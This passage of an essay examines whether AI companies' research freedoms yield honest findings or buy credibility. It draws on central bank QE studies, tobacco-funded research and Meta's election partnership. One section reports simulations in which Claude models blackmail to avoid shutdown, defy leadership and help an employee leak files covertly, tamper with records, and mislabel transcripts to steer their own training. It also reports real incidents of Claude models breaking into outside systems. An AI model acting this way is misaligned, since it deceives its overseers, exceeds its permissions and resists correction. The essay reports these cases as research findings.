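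Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the long documents that companies release with a new model, although companies report some of their worst test results there. They also relied on the wording of titles and abstracts, which Google's reviewers sometimes changed. Their count could therefore miss a paper on disinformation whose authors had to strike a positive tone.

Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, before the press reported its embargo. They gave competition and the lab's shift from pure research to building Gemini as possible reasons. Publication counts can't separate the two, because a researcher who moves to product work and one whose paper is stuck in internal review both publish less.

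### A trial that made coding assistants look worse

Individual findings are easier to judge than topic counts. In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reported an experiment on whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Tamkin worked at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had an obvious commercial interest in the answer being no.

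The experiment involved 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of Python code for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI had no effect. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to rule out chance.

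Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who just had it write the code averaged 39 percent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Participants chose these approaches themselves, so those who scored higher may have been more curious to begin with.

Shen and Tamkin registered their plan and marking scheme in advance, which made it harder to drop an unwelcome result. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings for cheating. Leaving the cheaters in would have made the two groups more alike and hidden much of the harm from using AI.

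The result gave employers a reason to restrict a product like Anthropic's for junior staff. Anthropic warned openly in its summary that productivity gains might come at the expense of the skills people need to check AI's work. Several things made the result less damaging to Anthropic, however. The assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Anthropic also mentioned in the summary that its coding tool has modes designed for learning, and explained that the result need not contradict its earlier claim that AI can speed up some tasks by 80 percent, because that claim concerned people who already had the skills. There is no public evidence that the study lost Anthropic any customers.

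The trial has little to do with the message that AI is powerful and dangerous, though it supports the related message that people must stay competent enough to supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin gave this as a reason for doing the study. But a company that wanted to make that point could have found a less awkward way than showing that its type of product weakens that competence.

Outsiders were finding much the same thing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which AI help improved immediate performance but left unaided ability flat or lower. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and got a more mixed result. Signs of AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary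 users, but not among those linked to the rosters of elite contests. This agreement makes the Anthropic result more believable, and it means that suppressing the paper would not have kept the problem secret for long.

A company can influence its research record without changing any results, by choosing which questions to ask. Staff of Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, with an MIT economist, tested GitHub's own coding assistant in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Programmers with access to the assistant built a simple web server 55.8 percent faster than those without it. This result is compatible with Shen and Tamkin's because this experiment measured speed and theirs measured learning. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. People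 will mostly answer that question with benefits, however honestly the researchers report the replies. A reviewer checking either paper for censorship would find nothing wrong.

### Claude and the fictional chief executive

Anthropic's best-known unflattering results come from simulations in which its Claude models misbehave. When the company released Claude 4, it later recalled, the detail that drew wide attention was that the model had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulated office to avoid being shut down. In July 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, in which Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies. The team included people at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and Lynch had done the work as an Anthropic fellow.

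In one scenario Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team at a fictional version of Anthropic. Its instructions included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". The company was about to announce that a new model could withstand an attack that put 150 examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed at 15 examples. It told the person responsible, then the team leader, then the company's leadership, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted this. After the launch, the person responsible resigned and the files vanished. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the email. Atlas then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee called Jenny, explained how she could get it out, and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies to look like an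 innocent question.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reported that the leader whom Atlas disobeyed was a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's real chief executive. The 14,000-word post had left this out, and his name appeared only in the transcripts. Anthropic had made those public, so it had not hidden the fact, but the omission made an embarrassing headline harder for journalists to write.

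The post doesn't show how often Claude would do this, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and had no reliable way to count the coaching. They did count how often a model itself sent confidential information outside the company, and found 9 cases in 260 runs across 13 models. None were in Opus 4.5's 20 runs.

The story could worry a business thinking of giving Claude access to its email. It also suited Anthropic in some ways, because it made Claude look capable and principled and supported the company's warnings about AI. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, told the Bureau that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to say that language models are very dangerous while presenting itself as the firm best placed to deal with them. Lynch said that even if Claude's motives were ethical, it was out of control.

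Shenk's suspicion fits some results in the same post better than others. In a scenario about a company founder hiding a $35,000 payment to himself, xAI's Grok 4.3 tampered with the records in 19 of 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Publishing a result like this does Anthropic no harm, because it makes AI look dangerous and competitors' AI look more dangerous than Anthropic's.

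Another experiment had the opposite result. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 percent of 90 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 74 percent, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers said instead that the "compliant" label would have this effect, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3 percent. The transcripts were the same, so the models were adjusting their answers to influence the training.

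This is much more awkward for Anthropic than the story about Jenny. AI companies use models to grade and monitor other models, and here Claude graded Claude unreliably. The problem extended to Petri, the Anthropic auditing tool that had produced the post's transcripts. When Opus 4.6 ran an audit with Petri and labeled the result, the label was wrong in all ten runs. Lynch and colleagues had also picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about, and warned that this made the comparison with rivals unfair to Claude. A company that only wanted to frighten people about AI while looking safer than its competitors would have had little reason to publish the post.

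### Admissions about real events

Simulated misconduct harms nobody outside the laboratory, so a company can report it fairly easily. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three real incidents, in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual safeguards for a test of hacking ability, and an error in an outside firm's test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator.

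These disclosures exposed Anthropic to complaints from the organisations affected and showed that it had failed to contain its own models. Silence would also have been risky, since a victim might have traced the intrusion. The fourth case is a good argument for outside access. Anthropic had already looked for these incidents and announced a number, which gave it a strong reason to get that number right, but it found the fourth only when it had to prepare records for someone else.

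Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contained admissions that are even harder to explain as advertising, because they make the company look careless without making its technology look impressive. The list in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) includes training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

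However, these were all official publications that management had decided to release. They are evidence of how candid Anthropic was willing to be in 2026, but they do not show that one of its researchers could have published the same facts if management had objected. We also can't learn much from them about Google, Meta or OpenAI, where the dispute over economic research concerned estimates of lost jobs.

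### Central bankers grading their own policy

Economists at central banks have been in a similar position for years, and their work allows a better comparison because university economists estimate the same numbers. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to support the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE), and their own economists studied whether it worked. These economists usually publish under a disclaimer that the views are theirs and not the bank's, much like a personal-capacity statement.

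*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compares 54 studies of how quantitative easing (QE) and similar policies affected output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area. In papers with at least one central bank author, the estimated peak increase in output averaged 1.75 percent, compared with 1.00 percent in papers by academics alone. For the price level, the averages were 1.79 and 0.54 percent. Every central bank paper that reported on statistical significance found a significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Central bankers also used more favourable language in their abstracts.

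The size of the gap is in dispute. Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, pointed out that a few very large estimates strongly affected the averages. When they used methods that give such outliers less weight, the gap shrank by more than half and they could no longer rule out chance as the explanation. The difference in language remained. Weale and Wieladek disclosed an interest, since papers they had written at the Bank of England were in the sample.

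Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in another *Fifty shades of QE* paper, replied that the outliers were not errors. Many came from respected journals, and central bankers had cited several in speeches, so they saw little sense in discounting the papers that had influenced policy most. They also found that the central bankers' figures were higher than the other group's at low, middle and high estimates, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. With only 54 studies, the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

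Fabo and colleagues then traced the job histories of 27 central bank economists, some with more than one paper, which gave 33 cases. Economists who reported larger effects on output tended to do better at their next change of position. An estimate one standard deviation higher went with an improvement of about 0.6 of a rank, where a full rank is the step from Economist to Senior Economist. The result is fragile because the sample is small, there was no such link for estimated effects on inflation, and the link with output was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people whose job had not changed within five years. It is also possible that more energetic economists report larger effects and would have been promoted anyway.

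The German Bundesbank is a useful case because its leaders openly opposed the European Central Bank's bond-buying. If economists lean towards their bosses' opinions, those at the Bundesbank should find that bond-buying had weaker effects. They did for output, where their estimates were 0.88 percentage points lower than academics' estimates, while those from other central banks were higher than academics'. Only two of the Bundesbank papers covered output, so this is weak evidence.

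### How a gap can arise without censorship

A central bank's research can lean one way even if every paper passes review on its merits. An economist who studies QE has to choose a model, a period and a main estimate from among several defensible ones. Someone who hopes for promotion may stop looking once the answer is one the bank will like, perhaps without noticing. Fabo and colleagues point out that the worry that an unwelcome result might be harmful can affect research even if it is unfounded. People who believe in central banking are also more likely to work at a central bank. The disclaimer that separates the economist's opinion from the bank's doesn't help, because the bank still controls the economist's career.

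Censorship may also contribute. Of the 24 central banks that answered a survey by Fabo and colleagues, 16 always required the head of research to approve a paper before release. Managers could use this step to remove bad news, but the survey doesn't show that they do. Or the academics may be the ones who are wrong. Fabo and colleagues say they do not know which group is closer to the truth. The European Central Bank published their paper in its own series, under the usual disclaimer, even though the finding went against the bank's interest.

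Some of these pressures would be stronger in an AI company. Many employees own shares, so a damaging result could reduce their wealth as well as their chances of promotion. Outsiders would also have more trouble noticing bias, because university computer scientists can't test a model that a company hasn't released, whereas university economists can study quantitative easing with public statistics. But a rival company would quickly hire a leading AI researcher, an advantage that central bank economists lack.

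The direction of the bias is harder to predict at an AI company. A central bank wants its policy to work, but an AI company may want its models to look safe to customers and dangerous to legislators. The Bundesbank result suggests looking at what the leaders believe. If staff lean towards management's opinion, researchers at Anthropic, whose leaders often warn about AI, should find more alarming behaviour than university researchers who test the same models, while researchers at a company whose leaders dismiss such dangers should find less. Anyone with access to released models could check this, as long as both groups used the same tests, and Lynch and colleagues have called for fixed, shared versions of their scenarios.

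### The missing counts

The published record shows that company research is not only advertising. Anthropic released a careful trial that made coding assistants look worse, and experiments in which its own models were the least trustworthy graders. But the record doesn't establish how often companies do this, and the central bank studies suggest that a body of honest papers may still favour the employer.

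The most useful evidence would be counts of the papers staff submitted for review and the papers reviewers refused. Suppose a company publishes 90 papers that are favourable to its products and 10 that are not. If staff had submitted 95 favourable papers and 11 unfavourable ones, reviewers treated the two kinds about equally. If staff had submitted 95 and 40, reviewers blocked three-quarters of the unfavourable papers. Outsiders would see the same 100 papers in both cases. A company could release these totals every year without revealing the contents of any draft, but someone independent would have to decide which results were unfavourable.

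Refusal counts would still miss the papers that nobody dared to write. If researchers hold back to protect their careers, a company could truthfully report that it had refused nothing. To detect the missing papers, outsiders would need a public register of planned safety tests, like the one for drug trials. Career data would also help, and researchers could start collecting them without any company's permission. Fabo and colleagues found job histories through online searches and public LinkedIn pages, and AI researchers' histories can be found the same way.

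## Why do companies grant these freedoms, and do they mainly buy credibility?

A company takes a risk when it lets its scientists publish unwelcome results or criticise the industry, so it presumably expects something in return. Economists and sociologists have suggested that this freedom may help the company hire, keep it in touch with outside science, or win it public trust. Most companies probably have more than one of these reasons, but each reason would lead managers to allow somewhat different things.

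| What the company wants | What it should allow most readily | When it should become stricter |
|---|---|---|
| To hire good scientists | Whatever sought-after researchers value, such as credit for their work | When researchers are easy to replace or will take money instead |
| To learn from outsiders | Methods and results that other scientists will discuss and build on | When outsiders have little left to teach it |
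| To gain credibility | Visible papers and opinions that leave important decisions alone | When a paper or opinion threatens a product or a contract |

### Do scientists accept lower pay in order to publish?

If scientists value publishing, an employer that allows it should be able to pay them less. Average salaries would not reveal this, because firms that allow publishing may also hire the best scientists, who get high offers from everyone. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, therefore compared the job offers each biologist received after postdoctoral training. Employers that let scientists publish offered the same person roughly a quarter less. The discount remained when Stern left out university jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. The sample was small and contained only biologists.

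Publishing may also make a firm's research more productive, and the firm might share the gains with its scientists. That would raise their pay, so Stern's discount could understate how much they value publishing.

People vary widely around this average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who trained at top institutions, wanted the most money to give up publishing. They also wanted higher pay than other candidates when the job allowed publishing, so letting stars publish doesn't make them cheap to hire.

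*The Price of Silence*, an earlier abstract by the same two researchers, describes 1,400 junior life scientists who named the lowest salary they would accept for jobs with different publishing rules. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. A firm could therefore keep its results secret without paying much extra, but it would risk hiring weaker scientists. The jobs were hypothetical, and people may respond differently to real offers.

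An AI company that needs a few dozen leading scientists may have to let them publish, even though many of their colleagues would hardly object if the company stopped allowing it. People also choose where to apply based on what they value. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about academic-style science and more about salary and resources than those who preferred universities.

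The desire to hire researchers is hard to separate from the desire to look good, because recruits are among the people a company wants to impress. Researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) understood that companies let staff publish both to attract other researchers and to appear to be at the cutting edge. Before Apple let its researchers publish, critics often took its silence as a sign that its machine learning had not got very far.

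These studies all concern the right to publish papers. None measured what scientists would pay for the right to criticise their employer, and there is no reason to assume they would pay the same amount for it.

### Learning from other people's science

In a 1990 article, "Absorptive Capacity", the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm can recognise and use outside knowledge only if its own staff already know a good deal about the subject. Staff gain much of that knowledge by doing research. This is a reason to employ scientists, but it doesn't explain why a firm would let them publish.

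In a 1998 study of large drug companies, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson counted the papers that company scientists had written with researchers at universities and other publicly funded institutions. Companies with more of these papers tended to reward staff for their standing among outside scientists, and they were also better at discovering drugs. A plausible reason is that scientists who publish hear about results and failures before they are published. But well-run companies may also just be better at both working with outside scientists and discovering drugs.

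The learning explanation fits AI in the 2010s, when much of the expertise was still in universities. According to *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), large firms had been retreating from research for three decades but had greatly increased their presence in AI research. AI companies could also publish openly for a while without losing much business, as AT&T could under its monopoly, because few of their papers described something a customer would pay for. But a company learns little from outsiders by letting an employee denounce its next launch, so the learning explanation accounts for the freedom to publish papers much better than the freedom to voice opinions.

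### The case that freedom buys credibility

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of legitimation in a 1977 article, "Institutionalized Organizations". They argued that organisations often set up departments, procedures and job titles because society considers them proper and having them brings trust and resources, whether or not they help with the work. If a procedure would interfere with the work, managers keep it on paper while people make the actual decisions elsewhere. Managers also avoid inspecting the results too closely, and everyone assumes that colleagues are acting in good faith.

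In an AI company run this way, the safety team and the publication committee would employ sincere people but have little effect on whether a model goes on sale. The company would also have little interest in measuring what they achieve. There are no public figures on refused papers or on how well whistleblowing systems work, which is consistent with this account, though ordinary legal caution could also explain it.

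Some companies go further and break up a team when its staff become troublesome. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which idealistic employees speak out, and the company then disbands their team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The article said Meta, Google and OpenAI had followed this pattern, with some variation at Google.

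*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes the most detailed comparison with another industry, tobacco. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking causes lung cancer, American tobacco companies published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a council that eventually spent over $130 million on independent research and could point to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to subjects other than tobacco's health effects, and the people in charge of funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

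Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies use research in a similar way. One of their examples is Google citing how many papers it has released on responsible AI. They also checked who had funded computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the 33 who had written on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 had received money directly from a large technology company. Including funding during graduate study and past employment raised the number to 32. They could not determine the funding of 16 other professors who had written on ethics.

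The two researchers argue that money can bias research without anyone intending it. They do not allege a plot, and they point out that outsiders know what tobacco executives intended only because lawsuits exposed the documents. Google itself used this reasoning when it dismissed work by a group critical of it on the grounds that Oracle, a competitor, had funded the work.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now leads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that recent progress in AI came mainly from huge amounts of data and computing power. She says that because a few companies own these resources, academics who want to study modern AI depend on those companies. She compares this with the US military's influence over science in the Cold War, when dissenters could expect punishment. She adds that companies neutralise criticism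 by funding and promoting their weakest critics.

Other writers call such arrangements ethics washing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the term in 2019 after serving on the European Union's expert group on AI. He accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to delay effective regulation.

On this view, the researchers can all be honest and every paper can be true. The company benefits from their honesty, because it gains nothing from employing critics whom nobody believes. It earns trust on subjects where candour does it little harm, and the public extends that trust to subjects on which the company stays silent. If Metzinger's charge is right, politicians may then also see less need for outside control.

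### What can the companies' defenders reply?

The tobacco comparison persuades partly by provoking disgust. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose it partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces, and they concede that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, are widely thought to have done more good than harm. The comparison also fits employees less well than professors, because a reader can see that an author works for Google but would have to search for a grant the author received years ago.

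A bigger difference is that tobacco companies paid for research that made the harm look uncertain, while researchers at AI companies are often the first to announce a danger. Anthropic's experiments on misbehaving models are an example. Critics answer that a frightening product also looks powerful, which is true of some of these results. But if critics always treat a company's silence as suppression and its disclosures of danger as marketing, no evidence could count in the company's favour.

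The AI Now Institute's *Critics raise alarm over Big Tech's most powerful tools* quotes Whittaker as saying, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue". In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and risked losing government business. The refusal may also have improved its reputation, but giving up revenue for a principle still contradicts her claim.

Employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the letter supporting SB 1047, against their employers' position, without any known punishment. This is evidence against Metzinger's version, in which companies tolerate internal critics to delay regulation, because companies with that aim should have stopped staff from campaigning for it. The evidence is only moderate, since California law protects employees' political activity and may have left the companies little choice.

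Staff have also changed decisions that were worth money. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. A company that wanted only the appearance of debate would have renewed it. But Google dropped the promise in February 2025, when it had strong competitors and a more willing customer. The next year it signed the deal that Alex Turner had opposed.

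### Soares and Nanda

For an individual researcher, the argument about credibility becomes a question of whether to keep quiet. In the 2025 online discussion where Neel Nanda described the limits on interviews, he and Nate Soares argued about whether safety researchers at AI companies should publicly favour a ban on the most dangerous AI.

Soares thought that many people, especially politicians, cannot tell whether the race to build superintelligence and its dangers are real, so they look to the scientists inside the companies. If those scientists discuss interesting technical ideas in interviews but never mention that they would rather everyone stopped, listeners conclude that the experts have things under control. Companies also use research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to justify continuing, so in his view the researchers' presence amounts to approval. He thought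 politicians would notice if the researchers all resigned and explained why.

He was asking only for a friendly aside in an interview, saying that the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better. He accepted that a company might object to a researcher who spent hours on every podcast condemning the industry. But if a company withdrew a researcher's permission to speak because of an aside, he would call that "alignmentwashing" and doubt that the company listened to its safety staff about anything else.

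Nanda disagreed with the proposed ban itself. He thought it had no realistic political chance and might not be the best solution, so a researcher's silence could reflect disagreement with Soares rather than fear. He also doubted that a few employees would add much when eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning of the danger and chief executives were not asking anyone to stop them. He would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees could be found to call for a ban.

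He feared losing influence if he spoke out. Executives might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening when it mattered, for instance when choosing safer training techniques. He thought ordinary restrictions on interviews were weak evidence of how a company treats safety arguments, because the staff who impose them are there to prevent bad headlines and seldom decide how to build a model.

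Nanda and Soares agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both valued attempts to change minds inside the companies, and both saw that guarded interviews can mislead viewers. Nanda thought this drawback was worth accepting, and that audiences should always assume a company's representative is holding back. Soares thought the stakes were too high to rely on audiences to do that. They also disagreed about which kind of influence matters more. The kind Nanda favored is hard for outsiders to verify, since the conversations are private and the company seldom explains why it chose one technique over another.

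One of Nanda's arguments also supports the other side. He said that if every alignment researcher quit, the companies could relabel ordinary work on getting models to follow instructions, and politicians would not notice. That makes any one researcher less important to the company's reputation, but it also means that politicians would be trusting a label they cannot check, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan described.

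Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, particularly at OpenAI. In hindsight, there had often been nothing specific to fear. This person had once shared Nanda's view but now thought that working quietly from inside could strengthen the taboo.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, later tested part of the disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Dario Amodei's name appeared soon after publication. Nanda seems to have underestimated how many colleagues would speak up once the mood changed. But the letter only asked the US government to support international work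 on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, which is much milder than asking governments to shut everyone down. A junior employee who signs alongside the chief scientist also takes less risk than Soares had in mind.

### A critic who joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in autumn 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character, and he settled the rules on his public statements before he joined. He would need the company's approval to write about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects, including AI in general, as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself, and he would keep the communications staff informally updated. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the public writing he wanted to do.

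He used this freedom in the essay announcing the move, which he had shown to Anthropic's communications staff. He gave technology like Anthropic's a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

These statements are far stronger than the aside Soares wanted, and at least one company let an employee make them. Carlsmith was already known for his writing and could bargain before he signed, which most recruits can't do. He worried that safety-minded people who join a company signal more approval of it than they feel, and said he wrote the essay partly to show how limited his approval was. Some readers may still have found it reassuring that someone with such fears had examined Anthropic and decided to work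 there.

One reader replied that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views, but that those views did not seem to guide the company's lobbying. This was an impression, but he was right to compare employees' views with the company's lobbying. If staff can say in public that no company should be allowed to take this risk while their employer asks legislators for something weaker, their freedom to speak is separate from the company's decisions.

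Carlsmith had also decided to accept Anthropic shares for now, while acknowledging the conflict of interest. A participant in the discussion suggested that a warning might be more believable when it goes against the speaker's financial interests. They thought this would persuade colleagues more than the public, because outsiders can't tell what is good for the company, and many assume that talk of extinction is good for business.

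### What happened when competition increased?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI research soon became much more valuable to competitors. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, and DeepMind later introduced its embargo. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of 11 years of papers from five leading AI conferences, suggests, but does not measure, that industry may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to applications as AI became more profitable.

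Companies were competing harder than ever for researchers in these years, so if hiring were the main reason for openness, they should have become more open. Instead, they offered enormous pay packages. They seem to have been paying scientists to give up publishing, the reverse of Stern's discount, and Sauermann and Roach's survey suggests that many scientists would have given it up for little extra pay. The learning explanation fits the change better. By then the leading companies had better models and far more computing power than any university, so they had less to learn from outsiders and more to lose to rivals who read their papers.

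Companies became more secretive about research papers but did not restrict employees' opinions in the same way. Staff at several companies signed public letters in 2024 and 2026, apparently without being punished. An employee who says that the industry is moving too fast gives competitors nothing to copy, so a company can tolerate the criticism and keep a researcher who might otherwise leave. This pattern is also consistent with the legitimation view, since a company under growing scrutiny would want visible debate and fewer revealing papers.

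Safety research also remained fairly open, and companies' motives for publishing it are particularly hard to separate. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies can easily publish research on how models work internally, whereas some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep private because it could help attackers. It also notes that the founders of the three leading AI companies were partly motivated by reducing large-scale risks, so their companies may do more safety research than profit alone would justify. A leader who believes the danger is real would publish warnings even if they brought no recruits, knowledge or goodwill.

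### Does the freedom stop at commercial decisions?

As far as outsiders can tell, companies mostly grant these freedoms to gain credibility. Google's researchers met more resistance when their work came closer to search and advertising. Satrajit Chatterjee's critique of Google's chip-design paper came up while the company was discussing a large cloud deal. Google and OpenAI both signed with the Pentagon despite staff opposition. There is no well-known case in which researchers still working at an AI company stopped a major model release by objecting in public.

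The changes that staff did win usually required companies to give up less. OpenAI amended the wording of its Pentagon agreement, and Greg Brockman scrapped a political donation that some researchers had criticised, although staff pressure may have been only one of the causes in both cases. Google gave up more over Maven, and the promise it made at the time lasted less than seven years.

This pattern is weaker evidence for the legitimation view than it seems, because even a company that allowed public speech solely to attract researchers would keep the final say over its products. A better sign is how a company uses that freedom when someone challenges the company. After Google forced out Timnit Gebru, Jeff Dean cited more than 200 papers on responsible AI. The papers may have been excellent, and the researchers presumably did not write them to protect Google, but the number of papers could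 not show whether Google had treated Gebru's paper fairly. The list of universities in the Mississippi courtroom had the same defect.

### Can the same arrangement inform and legitimate?

A company can gain credibility by publishing criticism of itself, but that credibility depends on what the criticism reveals. Readers trust a company more after it publishes something embarrassing because they assume that a company interested only in its image would have kept quiet. If all the published criticism were trivial, readers would eventually notice and stop giving the company credit for it.

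Readers can extend that trust too far. Suppose an open company publishes eight out of ten unwelcome findings, whether or not they threaten sales, while a selective company publishes eight out of ten that don't threaten sales and none that do. A reader who sees an embarrassing but commercially harmless paper has learned something true about AI. But both companies were equally likely to publish it, so it gives the reader no reason to believe that its publisher would also reveal a flaw in next month's product. Even though nobody lied, a reader who feels reassured about the product has given the company credibility it did not earn.

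Credibility can also give staff and outsiders some power over a company, because it is something the company can lose. OpenAI gave up its claim on former employees' vested equity within a week of the first press report. A firm with no reputation for good intentions could have ignored the story.

Structures that exist for show can also start to affect what people do. In a 2010 study, "The Myth Incarnate", the sociologist Tim Hallett described an American primary school where official standards had long had little effect on what teachers did in class. When a new principal began to enforce the standards, the result was turmoil, because the teachers had got used to their independence. An AI company's published promises could likewise start to constrain it if a new chief executive, a regulator or a judge decided to take them literally.

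## Which terms make a right to dissent hold?

A judge who takes a company's promise literally can rely only on its wording. "We welcome open debate" commits the company to nothing that anyone could check. If the company promises to answer an author within 60 days, and to let the author publish if it misses that deadline, it has given up some control over the paper. Six terms, which a company can write into a contract or an internal policy, do the most to turn a good intention into a right.

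### The six terms

A closed list of grounds sets out every reason the company may give for refusing a paper. If the only grounds are privacy, trade secrets and misuse, a manager who dislikes a paper's conclusion has to base the objection on one of them. If the policy allows objections on grounds "including" those three, the company can still add others.

Many publication agreements set a deadline for review, but it protects the author only if the reviewer's silence counts as consent. Otherwise, an author whose reviewer misses the deadline still has no permission to publish.

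The person who decides a dispute should work outside the product line, so that their pay doesn't depend on the product or paper under criticism and their boss has no stake in it. Google's committee on Satrajit Chatterjee's critique did not meet this condition, because its chairman worked under one of the criticised authors. An appeal protects against a biased or mistaken reviewer if it goes to someone new who can overturn the decision. Everyone in a company ultimately answers to its chief executive, so a dispute about its most important product probably needs review by an outsider at some stage.

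A ban on retaliation needs a remedy. Employees must know who will investigate and what they can win, such as their job back, lost pay or shares that would have vested. They also need a workable rule of proof, because employers rarely admit to punishing someone for an opinion. Under several American whistleblower laws, employees have to show only that their report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. A company could adopt that rule by contract for employees who publish or disagree in public.

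Finally, the company can publish how many papers it refused each year and on which grounds. These counts come too late to help a researcher whose paper was refused, but they would show, for example, whether "accuracy" had become the reason given for nearly every refusal.

### Outside academics at Meta

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected users during that year's US election. Two professors led the academic team and chose 15 other researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Facebook (2020) promised to register the study plans in advance, so people could check that it "didn't hide any of the results". The academics controlled the studies' design and the interpretation of the results. Meta covered the costs, but the academics took no money from it for themselves.

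Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sat through more than 500 hours of meetings as an independent observer of Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US election. In *Science*, he found the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not consider it a model for others. He explained his judgment in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta had claimed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

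Wagner objected mostly to what happened before anyone wrote a paper. Meta kept the raw data, could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features to test on users. One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood Meta to have refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

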